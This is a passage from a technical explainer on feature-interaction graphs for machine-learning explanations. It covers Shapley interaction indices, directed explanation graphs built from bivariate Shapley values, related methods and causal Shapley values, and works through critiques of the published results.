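The AND and the plain pairs differ only in their node values, so they would look the same in a drawing that shows only edges. The variant has the same order-2 graph as the AND, including the node values. Only a drawing at order 3 distinguishes these two, because the AND then has a single hyperedge and nothing else.

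Muschalik and colleagues encountered this problem in a network trained to recognize benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms. In a 21-atom molecule with such a ring, the six ring atoms as a group had the largest positive Möbius coefficient. A Shapley-Taylor graph at order 2 would divide that coefficient equally among 15 edges.

Muschalik and colleagues drew an order-2 Shapley-Taylor graph for pyridine, which has a nitrogen atom in place of one of benzene's carbons. The network correctly classified it as not benzene. The nitrogen's node had a value of zero, but it had edges to the neighboring carbons. They suspect that these edges come from larger groups of atoms, since the index assigns all effects of larger groups to pairs, but the order-2 graph alone cannot confirm this.

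A pairwise graph can also hide differences between models. Muschalik and colleagues compared two mutation-predicting networks, one with a linear output layer and one without. The networks' Möbius coefficients differed substantially, but their lower-order graphs were similar, and both highlighted the same chemical group, NO₂. The similarity suggests that the networks rely on similar features, but it doesn't show whether they combine the atoms in the same way.

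Two pages of shapiq's documentation show the effect on tabular data, using the same boosted trees and the same California house. In the *Visualization Catalog*, which uses k-SII at order 2, the strongest edge is 0.30 and joins features 6 and 7. In the *SI Graph Plot*, which uses Faith-Shap at order 3, the strongest interaction is 0.20 and joins features 1, 6 and 7. The pair of 6 and 7 is no longer among the ten largest values, so it is at most about 0.16. Some of the change may come from the different index and from sampling, since both pages used a budget of 200 evaluations for a game with 256 coalitions.

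*HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how settings such as the learning rate affect a learning algorithm's performance, measures how much a graph loses. For each coalition, it compares v with the sum of all the graph's values inside that coalition. In the loan example, the order-2 graph gives A alone 5 points and A and B together 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, but the true value is 6 in both cases. The graph is off by one point for every coalition except the empty and full ones, which it matches.

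*HyperSHAP* summarizes these errors as an R², the share of the variation in v that the graph reproduces. For the six coalitions between empty and full in the loan example, R² is 0.72 at order 2 and 1 at order 3. At order 1 it is −0.31, so adding up Shapley values predicts these six scores worse than using their average for each one.

On four benchmarks for tuning learning algorithms, *HyperSHAP* found an R² of almost 1 with groups of up to three settings. Larger interactions existed but contributed little. This result may not hold for other models, but R² can be used for them too, and including it in the caption would let readers see when an order-2 graph is a poor summary.

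### Thresholds and clutter

Hyperedges soon make the drawing unreadable, because 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Analysts therefore usually omit weak interactions. shapiq can filter interactions by absolute value, rank, sign or group size, and each filter has side effects.

The most general problem with hiding weak edges is that the visible values no longer add up to the prediction. If the analyst removes the faint edge of −1 from the order-2 loan graph, the remaining values add up to 15 points, but the applicant's score is only 14 above the baseline. The gap can be much larger when there are many weak edges. Suppose that a prediction is 3 points above the baseline and that 180 of the 190 pairs have a value of 0.01 each. Each edge is negligible, but together they account for 1.8 points, more than half of the total. If half of them were negative instead, they would cancel out,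 but the filtered graph could look the same.

Some of shapiq's other plots show the small interactions as a combined remainder. The waterfall plot, which stacks the values from the baseline to the prediction, puts them in an "other" category. The graph has no such category, so the remainder has to go in the caption, as in "We omitted 180 edges below 0.05, which add up to 1.8."

Limiting the number of values can remove more edges than expected, because nodes also count toward the limit. In the California example, the seven largest values include only one pair and one triple. Filtering by sign removes either all redundancy or all synergy, depending on which sign is filtered out.

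Filtering by group size is the easiest to misunderstand, because hiding the hyperedge in an order-3 graph does not produce the order-2 graph. In the order-3 loan graph, hiding it leaves nodes of 6, 4 and 2 and an edge of −4, which add up to 8. The order-2 graph has three edges, and its values add up to 14. An analyst who wants a complete explanation without hyperedges should recompute the values at order 2.

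A threshold should at least exceed the sampling error of the edges, but noise can also come from the value function. In *HyperSHAP*, v(S) is the best performance that a random search finds when only the settings in S may vary. Searches of up to 1,000 configurations gave unstable graphs, and the interactions among larger groups shrank as the search grew. The graphs changed much less between 10,000 and 100,000 configurations. Hyperedges that disappear with more computation are probably artifacts.

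For large groups, an UpSet plot is often clearer. *HyperSHAP* uses one alongside the graph. The plot shows each interaction as a bar, in order of absolute value, and marks the members of its group in a grid underneath. This avoids crossing lines but makes it harder to see that several interactions share a feature. Bar charts with one bar per feature, divided by interaction size, have the more serious drawback that readers generally cannot tell which features interact, as Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge about their own version.

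Clustering can help organize a graph that is still crowded after filtering. The 2021 paper on network plots gives an example from a random forest fitted to college application data. The graph keeps only the pairs with strong interactions and groups the features that interact strongly with one another. Applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates stand out as a tightly connected trio. However, three strong edges do not establish a three-way interaction, as the comparison with the AND game shows.

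### From single predictions to a dataset

Each graph so far describes a single prediction. To describe a model's behavior across a dataset, the analyst can explain many predictions and average either the signed or the absolute values of each edge. These two averages can differ greatly.

In the model f = x1·x2, suppose the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. With marginal removal, the interaction equals the product, so it is 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and −1 at the other two points. The signed average is zero, so the dataset graph has no edge, even though the model is purely an interaction. The mean absolute value is 1.

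The same cancellation occurs in any model when the features are independent. Every function in the ANOVA decomposition except the constant then averages zero over the data, and so do the interaction values built from these functions. A graph of signed averages over the whole reference population would therefore be blank. When the features are correlated, the averages can be nonzero but misleading. If x1 and x2 have means of zero, the average marginal interaction in f = x1·x2 is twice their covariance, so its sign depends on how the features correlate in the data, even though the model is fixed.

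For this reason, most dataset-level charts use absolute values. For M predictions, the edge between i and j is

I(i, j) = (1/M) Σ |Φ_k(i, j)|,

with the sum running over the predictions. SLDS LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same formula for Shapley values and notes that it shows no direction of effect. An edge could come from consistent synergy, consistent redundancy or a mixture of both. Absolute values also do not add up to any prediction, so a dataset graph loses the property that defines the SI-Graph.

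Absolute values have a further problem when the edges are estimates. If two features never interact but each estimated edge has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the mean absolute value approaches 0.8s as the number of explained predictions grows. Only more model evaluations per prediction can reduce this value. In a signed average, independent errors cancel out.

In shapiq, the dataset-level bar chart averages absolute values, whereas the general function for combining explanations averages signed values by default. The same interaction can therefore have a long bar in the chart but no edge in a graph, so the caption should state which average the analyst used.

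Missing values can also distort the result. In an example from the shapiq documentation, one of two explanations gives a pair a value of 0.60 and the other does not list the pair. The function returns an average of 0.60. If the pair is missing because its value was zero, the correct average is 0.30. This can happen when fitted trees never found the interaction in some of the predictions. Filling the gaps with zeros before averaging solves the problem in that case, but not when a threshold has removed small nonzero values.

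A graph can keep some information about sign by using the mean absolute value for edge width and reporting the percentage of predictions in which the edge is positive. Separate graphs for meaningful subgroups are better still, because a single graph of the whole dataset would hide, for instance, the sign change in the effect of smoking in Oh's insurance model.

### Graphs that look similar

Some graphs in explainable machine learning also have features as nodes and weighted edges, but the edges do not represent interactions in the model.

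*ShapG* (Zhao, Liu and Parilina, 2025) builds its graph from correlations between features. It goes through the pairs from the strongest correlation to the weakest and adds an edge if at least one of the two features has no edge yet. To save time, it scores each feature using only coalitions with features within a few steps of it in the resulting sparse graph. A coalition's payoff is the predictive accuracy of a model trained on that coalition's features alone.

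The method outputs one importance score per feature. Zhao and colleagues report more accurate explanations than existing methods on two datasets, and shorter running times than two common SHAP estimators. These results are evidence only about the scores, not the edges, which would be the same for any model trained on the same data. The method assumes that features far apart in the correlation graph have little joint effect, which is false when a model multiplies two independent features.

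Zhao and colleagues want every feature to be reachable from every other, but their pseudocode for building the graph does not ensure this. Suppose there are four features, and the two strongest correlations are between A and B and between C and D. The pseudocode stops after adding those two edges, which leaves the pairs unconnected. The fast version of ShapG would then never evaluate A together with C.

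Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, builds edges from SHAP values. Two features get a strong edge if their SHAP values tend to be large for the same cases. The default measure is the cosine similarity of the absolute values:

w(i, j) = Σ |φ_i| |φ_j| / √( Σ φ_i² × Σ φ_j² ),

where the sums run over all cases. Moradi then keeps an edge only if each feature is among the other's strongest neighbors, and applies an algorithm that divides the graph into densely connected groups, called modules.

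Two small models show how the three types of edge differ. The features are standard normal, and the SHAP and interaction values use marginal removal:

| What the edge measures | x1 + x2, correlation 0.8 | x1·x2, independent features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute interaction | 0 | 0.64 |
| Correlation between features | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cosine of absolute SHAP values | 0.85 | 1 |

The cosine is high in both models, so it cannot distinguish correlation from interaction. It would be 0.64 even for x1 + x2 with independent features, because products of absolute values are never negative and so cannot cancel out. Moradi's pruning step removes many such edges in large graphs, but it prunes by rank, not by testing for interaction.

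Moradi compared the method with a graph of mean absolute SHAP interaction values on simulated data with known groups of features. Agreement with the true groups (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level) was 0.78 for Moradi's graph, 0.69 for the interaction graph and 0.52 for a graph of raw correlations. The intervals for the first two overlap. Some of the simulated groups consisted of correlated features with purely additive effects, which an interaction graph should not connect. The comparison tests how well each graph finds groups of related features, so a lower score does not mean that the interaction graph describes interactions less well.

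The modules can still be useful. In one test, replacing 128 SHAP values with 18 module totals lowered a classifier's performance only from 0.912 to 0.909, on a scale where 1 is perfect. To test whether two modules interact, Moradi separately compares the effect of removing both with the effects of removing each alone. This second-order difference between groups of features was positive for education and income in the tests on fairness data.

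## Adding direction to the edges

An edge in an interaction graph gives a pair of features a single value, so it cannot show that the first feature makes the second irrelevant but not the reverse. In *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2022, Masoomi, Hill and colleagues proposed replacing each edge with two arrows that can have different values. They called the result a directed explanation graph.

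Masoomi and colleagues' main example is a short movie review, "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a neural network classifies as negative. SHAP identifies three influential words: "worst" and "awful", which push the prediction toward negative, and "surprisingly", which pushes it toward positive. The directed graph has an arrow from "surprisingly" to "worst" but not one back. They conclude that "surprisingly" has no influence once "worst" is present, while "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. They therefore consider the SHAP score of "surprisingly" misleading.

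No arrow connects "worst" and "awful" in either direction. Once the network has one of them, the other adds nothing, and Masoomi and colleagues call them interchangeable. "The" and "movie" have arrows going out but none coming in, because they have no influence whichever other word is present. Masoomi and colleagues argue that neither single scores nor symmetric interaction values can reveal such relationships.

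### Bivariate Shapley values

The arrows carry bivariate Shapley values. The arrow from j to i keeps only those terms of i's Shapley value in which the coalition already contains j:

arrow(j → i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains j but not i. The weights are the same as before.

The order table for the loan example gives the same values. B arrives before A in three of the six orders, and A then adds 2, 8 and 8 points. The value of the arrow from B to A is the sum of these contributions divided by the total number of orders, or 18/6 = 3. In the other three orders, A arrives before B, and B adds 0, 6 and 6 points, so the arrow from A to B is 12/6 = 2.

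The table lists all six arrows. The last column is for a second model, which adds 6 points for A, 4 for B and 2 for C.

| Influence of | When this feature is present | Loan model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 2 | 2 |
| A | C | 11/3 | 3 |
| C | A | 3 | 1 |
| B | C | 8/3 | 2 |
| C | B | 3 | 1 |

In the additive model, every arrow into a feature is half of that feature's effect, because any other feature arrives before it in half of the orders. The two arrows between A and B are the same in both models, although A and B interact only in the loan model. An arrow therefore measures how much influence a feature keeps when the other arrives first, not whether the two interact. Two unequal arrows don't show an interaction, because they also appear in every additive model whose features have unequal effects.

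In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) point out the same mixture in the model x1 + x1·x2² with a baseline of zero. When x2 is present, x1 keeps half of its own effect plus half of the interaction term. The half from its own effect would remain even if the interaction term were zero.

### Synergy, redundancy and plain addition

Three games with two features show which relationships the arrows can distinguish. In the OR game, the output is 1 if at least one feature is present. In the AND game, it is 1 only if both are present. In the additive game, each feature present adds 1 to the output.

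| Game | Each arrow | SII | Each Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1/2 | +1 | 1/2 |
| Additive | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The arrows distinguish the OR game, in which each feature makes the other redundant, from the other two games. But they are the same for the AND game, which consists only of an interaction, and the additive game, which has no interaction. The SII is different for all three games.

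Writing the Shapley values on the nodes makes the arrows easier to interpret. The arrow from j to i is the part of i's Shapley value that comes from orders in which j arrives before i, and the rest comes from orders in which i arrives before j. If the model is additive, the arrow is exactly half of i's Shapley value. In the AND game it is the whole Shapley value, and in the OR game it is zero.

This comparison can still miss an interaction when there are more features. In the loan example, A keeps 3 of its 6 points when B is present, and B keeps 2 of its 4 points when A is present. Both arrows are half, as if the two effects added up, yet their second-order difference is −4 without C and +2 with C. The two halves of a Shapley value weight these contexts differently, and here the differences happen to cancel.

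### Where the direction comes from

Subtracting one arrow from the other shows what their asymmetry measures. Let T be a context that contains neither i nor j. The arrow from j to i includes the contribution of i to the coalition "T with j", and the arrow from i to j includes the contribution of j to the coalition "T with i". These coalitions have the same size and so the same weight. The difference between the two contributions is

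[ v(T with i and j) − v(T with j) ] − [ v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) ] = v(T with i) − v(T with j).

The value of the two features together cancels out. Summing over all contexts gives

arrow(j → i) − arrow(i → j) = Σ [ (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 2)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T with j) ].

No coalition on the right contains both features, so the direction compares the strength of i without j to the strength of j without i and does not measure how they act together. In the loan example, A is worth 2 points more than B whether C is unknown (6 against 4) or known (8 against 6). These contexts have weights 1/6 and 1/3, so the arrows differ by 2/6 + 2/3 = 1.

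The difference between two Shapley values is a weighted sum of the same terms. This sum gives every context size the same total weight, whereas the arrows give more weight to larger contexts, in proportion to |T| + 1. With only two features, there is only one context, so the arrows always differ by half as much as the Shapley values.

With more features, the arrows can distinguish features that have the same Shapley value. In the loan example, B and C both have a Shapley value of 4, but B keeps 8/3 when C is present and C keeps 3 when B is present. B adds 2 points more than C when A is unknown and 2 points less when A is known. The Shapley values weight these two cases equally, while the arrows give the second case twice the weight of the first.

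In the movie review, the unequal arrows between "worst" and "surprisingly" therefore show that "worst" pushes the prediction toward negative more strongly when "surprisingly" is absent, which is largely clear from their SHAP scores already. The missing arrow is more informative because it shows that the network cannot be adding up separate effects for its words. In an additive model, "surprisingly" would keep half of its nonzero Shapley value when "worst" is present, but here it keeps none.

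### The redundancy graph

Masoomi and colleagues call feature i directionally redundant with respect to j if the arrow from j to i has zero weight. If the arrows in both directions have zero weight, i and j are mutually redundant. A second graph, the redundancy graph, has an unweighted arrow from j to i wherever i is directionally redundant with respect to j, so it contains exactly the arrows missing from the directed explanation graph.

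Estimated values are rarely exactly zero, so the analyst sets a threshold γ and treats any value whose absolute value is below γ as zero. Masoomi and colleagues used γ = 0.00001 in their experiments, and the resulting redundancy graphs typically had about half of the possible arrows.

The next step is to find groups of features that can all reach one another by following arrows, and to collapse each group into a single node. The collapsed graph has no cycles. Its sources, the nodes with no incoming arrows, stand for features that make others redundant. Its sinks, the nodes with no outgoing arrows, stand for features that others make redundant.

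The roles of source and sink are reversed between the directed explanation graph and the redundancy graph. "Worst" is a sink in the explanation graph because no other word keeps any influence when it is present. In the redundancy graph, it belongs to a source together with "awful".

### Ranking features with PageRank

Masoomi and colleagues rank features on a continuous scale by applying PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to the directed explanation graph. An imaginary walker moves from feature to feature, choosing each outgoing arrow with probability proportional to its value. With the usual settings, the walker jumps to a random feature 15% of the time. A feature's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

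In the loan example, the PageRank scores are 0.354 for C, 0.350 for A and 0.296 for B. The Shapley values instead put A first, with B and C tied. PageRank puts C first because the arrows emphasize large contexts, and C adds as much as A when all the other features are known.

PageRank requires positive weights, but arrows can have negative ones, so Masoomi and colleagues replace each weight x with ln(1 + e^x). This turns a missing arrow into one with a weight of 0.69. If v is a probability, every arrow's original weight lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and its converted weight lies between 0.47 and 0.97. The walker can then reach a redundant feature nearly as easily as an important one, so the ranking depends on fairly small differences. Personalized PageRank, a variant whose random jumps land more often on features with high Shapley values, slightly improved the results when Masoomi and colleagues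 removed many features.

### When redundancy carries over

Collapsing groups makes sense only if redundancy is transitive. If "bad" and "awful" are interchangeable, and so are "awful" and "terrible", then "bad" and "terrible" should be too. Masoomi and colleagues prove that redundancy is transitive if the value function is monotone, meaning that learning another feature never lowers v. Their example of such a function is the amount of information the known features contain about the correct label.

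The argument is short. If v is monotone, the terms in an arrow cannot be negative, so an arrow of zero means that every term is zero. Suppose that i adds nothing once j is known, and k adds nothing once i is known. Then for any coalition S that contains j,

v(S with k) ≤ v(S with i and k) = v(S with i) = v(S).

The inequality holds because v is monotone, and the two equalities follow from the two redundancies. So k adds nothing once j is known.

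The movie review does not meet this condition. "Surprisingly" has a negative Shapley value, so it must lower v in at least one context. Masoomi and colleagues also report that the value functions in their experiments can produce negative arrows, which is impossible for a monotone function.

Without this condition, positive and negative contributions can cancel, and the groups may be wrong. Consider a game with three features, P, Q and R:

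| Known features | none | P | Q | R | P, Q | P, R | Q, R | P, Q, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

When Q is known, P adds 2 if R is unknown and subtracts 1 if R is known. The weights are 1/6 and 1/3, so the arrow from Q to P is 2/6 − 1/3 = 0. The arrow from P to Q and both arrows between P and R are also zero, but the arrows between Q and R are 1/2 in each direction. Redundancy is therefore not transitive here, but the algorithm would still group all three features because Q and R are connected through P. The three features are not interchangeable either, since P alone gives 2, the same as all three together, while Q or R alone gives 0.

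Masoomi and colleagues also prove a bound for almost redundant features, which holds even if v is not monotone. If i never changes v by more than ε once j is known, and k never changes v by more than δ once i is known, the arrow from j to k is at most (2ε + δ)/2 in absolute value. (The paper prints a factor of d!/2, where d is the number of features, but the weights add up to 1/2.) The bound assumes a limit on each contribution, whereas the threshold γ limits only their weighted sum. In the game with P, Q and R, the weighted sums are zero even though P changes v by as much as 2 when Q is known.

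### Masking experiments

Masoomi and colleagues tested their graphs on seven datasets, using up to 500 predictions from each. One model used the activity of 1,077 genes to predict whether people smoked. Others classified photographs (CIFAR10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and movie reviews, or made predictions from three tables with 6 to 54 features. In one test, the researchers masked all the redundancy graph's sinks, which should be redundant, and separately masked all its sources. Their measure appears to be the share of predictions that stayed the same, since it reaches 100% for movie reviews although the classifier is right only 88.1% of the time.

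| Data | Sinks: features masked | Sinks: predictions kept | Sources: features masked | Sources: predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 1.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 62.7% |
| Photographs | 6.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| Digits | 77.7% | 100% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Reviews | 3.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| Census | 23.8% | 100% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| Divorce survey | 22.2% | 100% | 77.8% | 51.5% |
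| Drug survey | 43.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 48.5% |

Masking the sinks did little harm, but on most datasets this is weak evidence because there were few sinks. Nearly any method could find 3.5% of the words in a review that the classifier doesn't need, and masking the other 96.5% would harm nearly any prediction. The digit results are much more convincing. The models kept every prediction with more than three quarters of the image regions masked, but when the remaining 22.3% were masked instead, only 13.4% of predictions stayed the same, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The drug survey also supports the method, since the two masked sets were of similar size.

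Masoomi and colleagues also tested the groups of mutually redundant features. They masked random members of each group until only one was left, and this had little effect on accuracy. They then formed groups with the same algorithm from three symmetric measures: SII, Shapley-Taylor and Shapley excess (the Shapley value of two features merged into one, minus the sum of their separate Shapley values). Masking members of those groups reduced accuracy more. They conclude that direction is critical for finding mutually redundant features.

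The comparison does not support this conclusion, because the algorithm searches for values near zero. Zero indicates redundancy in a bivariate Shapley value, but in a symmetric interaction value it indicates that the features' effects are additive. Given the SII, the algorithm would therefore group the two features of the additive game, where losing either one matters, and separate those of the OR game, which are interchangeable. Mutual redundancy is symmetric, so it does not require direction. A fairer test would search the symmetric values for strong negative interactions and compare them with the features' separate effects.

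The choice of output affects the arrows, as it does undirected edges. In these experiments, v was the probability of the predicted class, which cannot exceed 1. If the log odds start at 0 and two words each add 5, either word alone raises the probability from 50% to 99.3%. The other word can then add very little, so each arrow is only about 0.003. If v is the log odds instead, each arrow is 2.5 and neither word is redundant. "Worst" and "awful" may seem interchangeable partly because either word is enough to make the network almost certain.

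The threshold is also very small compared with the likely sampling error. Masoomi and colleagues used 1,000 random orders for each feature. If the contributions behind an arrow have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the standard error is about 0.0003, which is 30 times the threshold. A feature can therefore pass reliably only if it changes almost nothing in nearly every sampled order.

### Estimation and running time

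Estimating the arrows requires few additional model runs. For each random order, the sampling algorithm records how much i adds when it joins and credits this amount to the arrow from each feature that came before i. The same orders give the Shapley values. Because j precedes i in only half of the orders, Masoomi and colleagues recommend twice as many samples as for Shapley values.

The faster version uses KernelSHAP, the regression estimator for Shapley values, and runs the model once on each sampled coalition. Then, for each feature j, it sets the outputs of all coalitions without j to zero and repeats the regression. The number of model runs does not have to grow with the number of features.

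Explaining one prediction from the 1,077 genes took 5,942 seconds with random orders and 36 seconds with regression. The times were 207 and 1.9 seconds for reviews of up to 400 words, and 2.7 and 0.20 seconds for the 12 census features. Shapley excess would have taken 838,200 seconds, or almost ten days, for the genes. In a test that removed the lowest-ranked features first, the random-order version preserved the predictions best across the datasets, and the regression version was slightly less accurate.

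### The asymmetric Shapley interaction value

Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, consider bivariate Shapley values noisy and propose an alternative for language models. Their asymmetric Shapley interaction value measures how much the presence of j changes the contribution of i. For a negative review that contains "not" and "funny", they expect "funny" to affect the influence of "not" more than "not" affects that of "funny". The method also covers groups of words, but for two single words the formula is

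ASIV(j → i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × { [ v(S with i) − v(S) ] − [ v(S without j, with i) − v(S without j) ] },

where S again runs over the coalitions that contain j but not i.

The subtraction removes the effect that i would have anyway. The value is −1/2 for the OR game, 1/2 for the AND game and 0 for the additive game, so it measures interaction, unlike an arrow in the directed explanation graph.

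However, it has no direction. To see this, write S as "T with j", where T contains neither feature. The expression in braces becomes

v(T with i and j) − v(T with j) − v(T with i) + v(T),

which is the second-order difference. The weight becomes (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 2)! / n!, which depends only on the size of T. Swapping i and j changes neither the difference nor the weight, so ASIV(j → i) always equals ASIV(i → j).

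The remaining index is symmetric too, with more weight on large contexts. Multiplied by two, it has the same weights as Shapley-Taylor at order 2, but assigned to context sizes in reverse order. In the loan example, the value for A and B is −4/6 + 2/3 = 0 in both directions, and the values for A and C and for B and C are both 2. Baniecki and colleagues also get equal values in both directions for their two-feature model, although they list the index as directional.

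Lu and colleagues' published estimates differ by direction. For the sentence "you might not buy the ideas", which a language model classified as negative, the estimate is 0.0444 for the arrow from "might" to "not" and 0.0149 for the arrow from "not" to "might". Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to the meaning of the words, since "might" indicates little about the sentiment. For "buy" and "the", the two estimates have opposite signs, at 0.0028 and −0.0558.

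Since the exact values are equal, these gaps must come from estimation or from the program. Lu and colleagues used 500 random draws to estimate each value. If a single draw had a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two independent estimates would have a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the gap between the arrows for "might" and "not". Estimating both directions from the same draws would show whether any gap remains.

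Lu and colleagues still report better results than existing methods gave. They tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 1,000 short movie reviews and 100 Yelp reviews. They ranked the words by applying PageRank to the arrows, deleted the top 20% and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell on average. A larger fall suggests that the ranking found more influential words.

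| Method | Movies, BERT | Movies, RoBERTa | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate Shapley | 0.079 | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| SII | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| Best of three other methods | 0.106 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.055 |
| ASIV, missing words replaced with random text | 0.193 | 0.429 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| ASIV, missing words replaced with blank filler | 0.148 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.061 |

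The exact values have no direction, so direction cannot explain these gains. Some of the gains may come from the greater weight on large contexts, which resemble a review with only a few words deleted. The removal rule clearly matters too. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, replacing missing words with random text instead of blank filler raised the score from 0.166 to 0.429, a larger gain than switching methods produced when both used blank filler.

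### A later version based on information

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) defines asymmetric interaction differently. For single features, the value is the symmetric Banzhaf interaction index, computed for the log probability of the predicted class, minus the average interaction of the conditioning feature j with all other groups of features.

The two arrows between a pair of features can now differ, but only because of the second part, which depends on j alone. The difference between the arrow from j to i and its reverse equals the average interaction of i minus that of j. A single ranking of the features by average interaction therefore determines every direction in the graph, so no direction reflects anything specific to a pair.

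Lu uses these arrows to study what happens when a replacement word itself influences the prediction. For example, a BERT model classifies the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To compute the contribution of "plot", the algorithm compares texts with and without it. In one comparison, the probability of a negative review is 0.7113 for "plot is fun but vague" and 0.8203 for "script is fun but vague". The contribution of "plot" then looks negative because "script" pushes more strongly toward the predicted class.

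As a remedy, Lu gives more weight to replacement words about which the classifier is uncertain. In tests on five text datasets, this made the Shapley rankings more faithful to the models. The result supports the reweighting, which does not require computing any arrows.

### Explaining an explanation

Baniecki and colleagues instead ask how much feature j influences the score that an explanation gives to feature i. They keep i present and treat its score as the payoff in a new game among the other features. The arrow from j to i represents the Shapley value of j in this game. They call this value a meta-attribution.

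Suppose the score is itself a Shapley value. In the loan example, A scores 6 when it is the only feature. If the game contains only A and B, A's Shapley value is (6 + 2)/2 = 4. It is 6 with A and C, and also 6 with all three features. B changes A's score by −2 if it joins before C and by 0 if it joins after C, for an average of −1. C changes A's score by 0 if it joins before B and by +2 if it joins after B, for an average of +1. A's solo effect and the two arrows add up to its Shapley value, 6 − 1 + 1 = 6.

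Bivariate Shapley values don't divide a feature's score into an individual part and interactions, because their arrows contain parts of the features' own effects. The new arrows do, but they have no direction when the score is a Shapley value. Baniecki and colleagues prove that each one is half the pair's Shapley-Taylor value, so the arrow from A to B is also −1.

The edges gain direction when the score comes from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in a feature. A simple method, gradient × input, multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output. For x1 + x1·x2² with a baseline of zero, the arrow from x2 to x1 has weight I and the arrow from x1 to x2 has weight 2I, where I is the interaction term x1·x2². With integrated gradients, which average the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input, the weights are I/3 and 2I/3.

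The asymmetry comes from squaring x2. If the analyst stored z = x2² as the feature instead, the model would be x1 + x1·z. Its predictions would be the same, but the arrows would be equal under both methods. The direction of a gradient-based arrow can therefore depend on how the analyst encodes a feature. Methods that only remove whole features don't have this problem, because x2 and z are either both known or both missing.

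Baniecki and colleagues applied the approach to Google's language model Gemma 3, using a method that traces the output back to the input words. In a prompt about a radiology report, "pulmonary" became more important when "embolism" was present, whereas removing "pulmonary" would have made "embolism" more important. They describe this part of their work as a qualitative study of a few prompts.

Their larger benchmark used models that match text with images. Each test combined four images into a grid and measured the share of an explanation's interaction that fell between a word and its matching image. With four named objects, this share rose from 0.25, the chance level, to 0.84 for one gradient method on CLIP. A method based on Banzhaf interactions reached 0.79. These results show that the arrows connect the right words and image regions. They don't test direction, because Baniecki and colleagues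 measured only how words influence the scores of image regions, not the reverse.

### Choosing and labeling arrows

Bivariate Shapley values help find features that a model may not need once it has others. The graph should show Shapley values on its nodes so readers can compare each arrow's value with half of the corresponding node's value. Before calling a feature redundant, the analyst should also check whether its individual positive and negative contributions cancel out. An undirected graph is better for finding interactions.

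The caption should explain what an arrow means, since authors draw arrows for the same quantity in opposite directions. Masoomi and colleagues draw the arrow from the feature that is present to the one whose influence they measure, while Baniecki and colleagues reverse it when they restate the method. Neither arrow means that one feature causes another.

For a single important pair, a small table is clearer than two arrows. In the loan example, it would list the points that A and B each add:

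| | Other feature of the pair missing, C unknown | Other missing, C known | Other present, C unknown | Other present, C known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B adds | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

If C is unknown, B is redundant once A is known, but A still adds 2 points once B is known. If C is known, neither A nor B is redundant, and each strengthens the other. The arrows of 3 and 2 don't show either pattern.

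## Asking whether one feature causes another

None of the graphs described so far shows that changing one feature would change another. Every edge and arrow comes from v, which contains only outputs for different sets of known features. For example, a bivariate Shapley arrow from income to debt measures how much debt still influences the prediction once income is known. The arrow could be just as strong if income had no effect on debt.

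Adding the data does not settle whether x1 causes x2, because the two features can have the same correlation if x1 causes x2, if x2 causes x1, or if something else causes both. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out that one generally cannot recover causal information from observations alone. An analyst who wants to make a causal claim therefore has to supply a causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects.

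### The same data with the cause running either way

Suppose a model of two features, x1 and x2, uses only x2, so f = x2. Both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of this form to compare causal structures. In one of its examples, x1 is the season, x2 is the temperature and the output is the number of bikes people rent.

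This is the earlier example of a model that ignores one feature, with x1 and x2 swapped. The interaction is 0 under marginal removal and −0.8 under conditional removal. Neither calculation uses the direction of causation, so neither result can reveal it.

Heskes and colleagues' alternative is removal by intervention. It sets the known features to their values and lets the other features respond as they would in the world:

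v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

The "do" is computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If x1 causes x2, setting x1 to 1 raises the average of x2 to 0.8, and the interaction is again −0.8. If x2 causes x1, setting x1 has no effect on x2, just as changing a thermometer's reading does not warm the air. Then x1 alone gives 0, and the interaction is also 0.

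| Removal | x1 causes x2 | x2 causes x1 | A hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| By intervention | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

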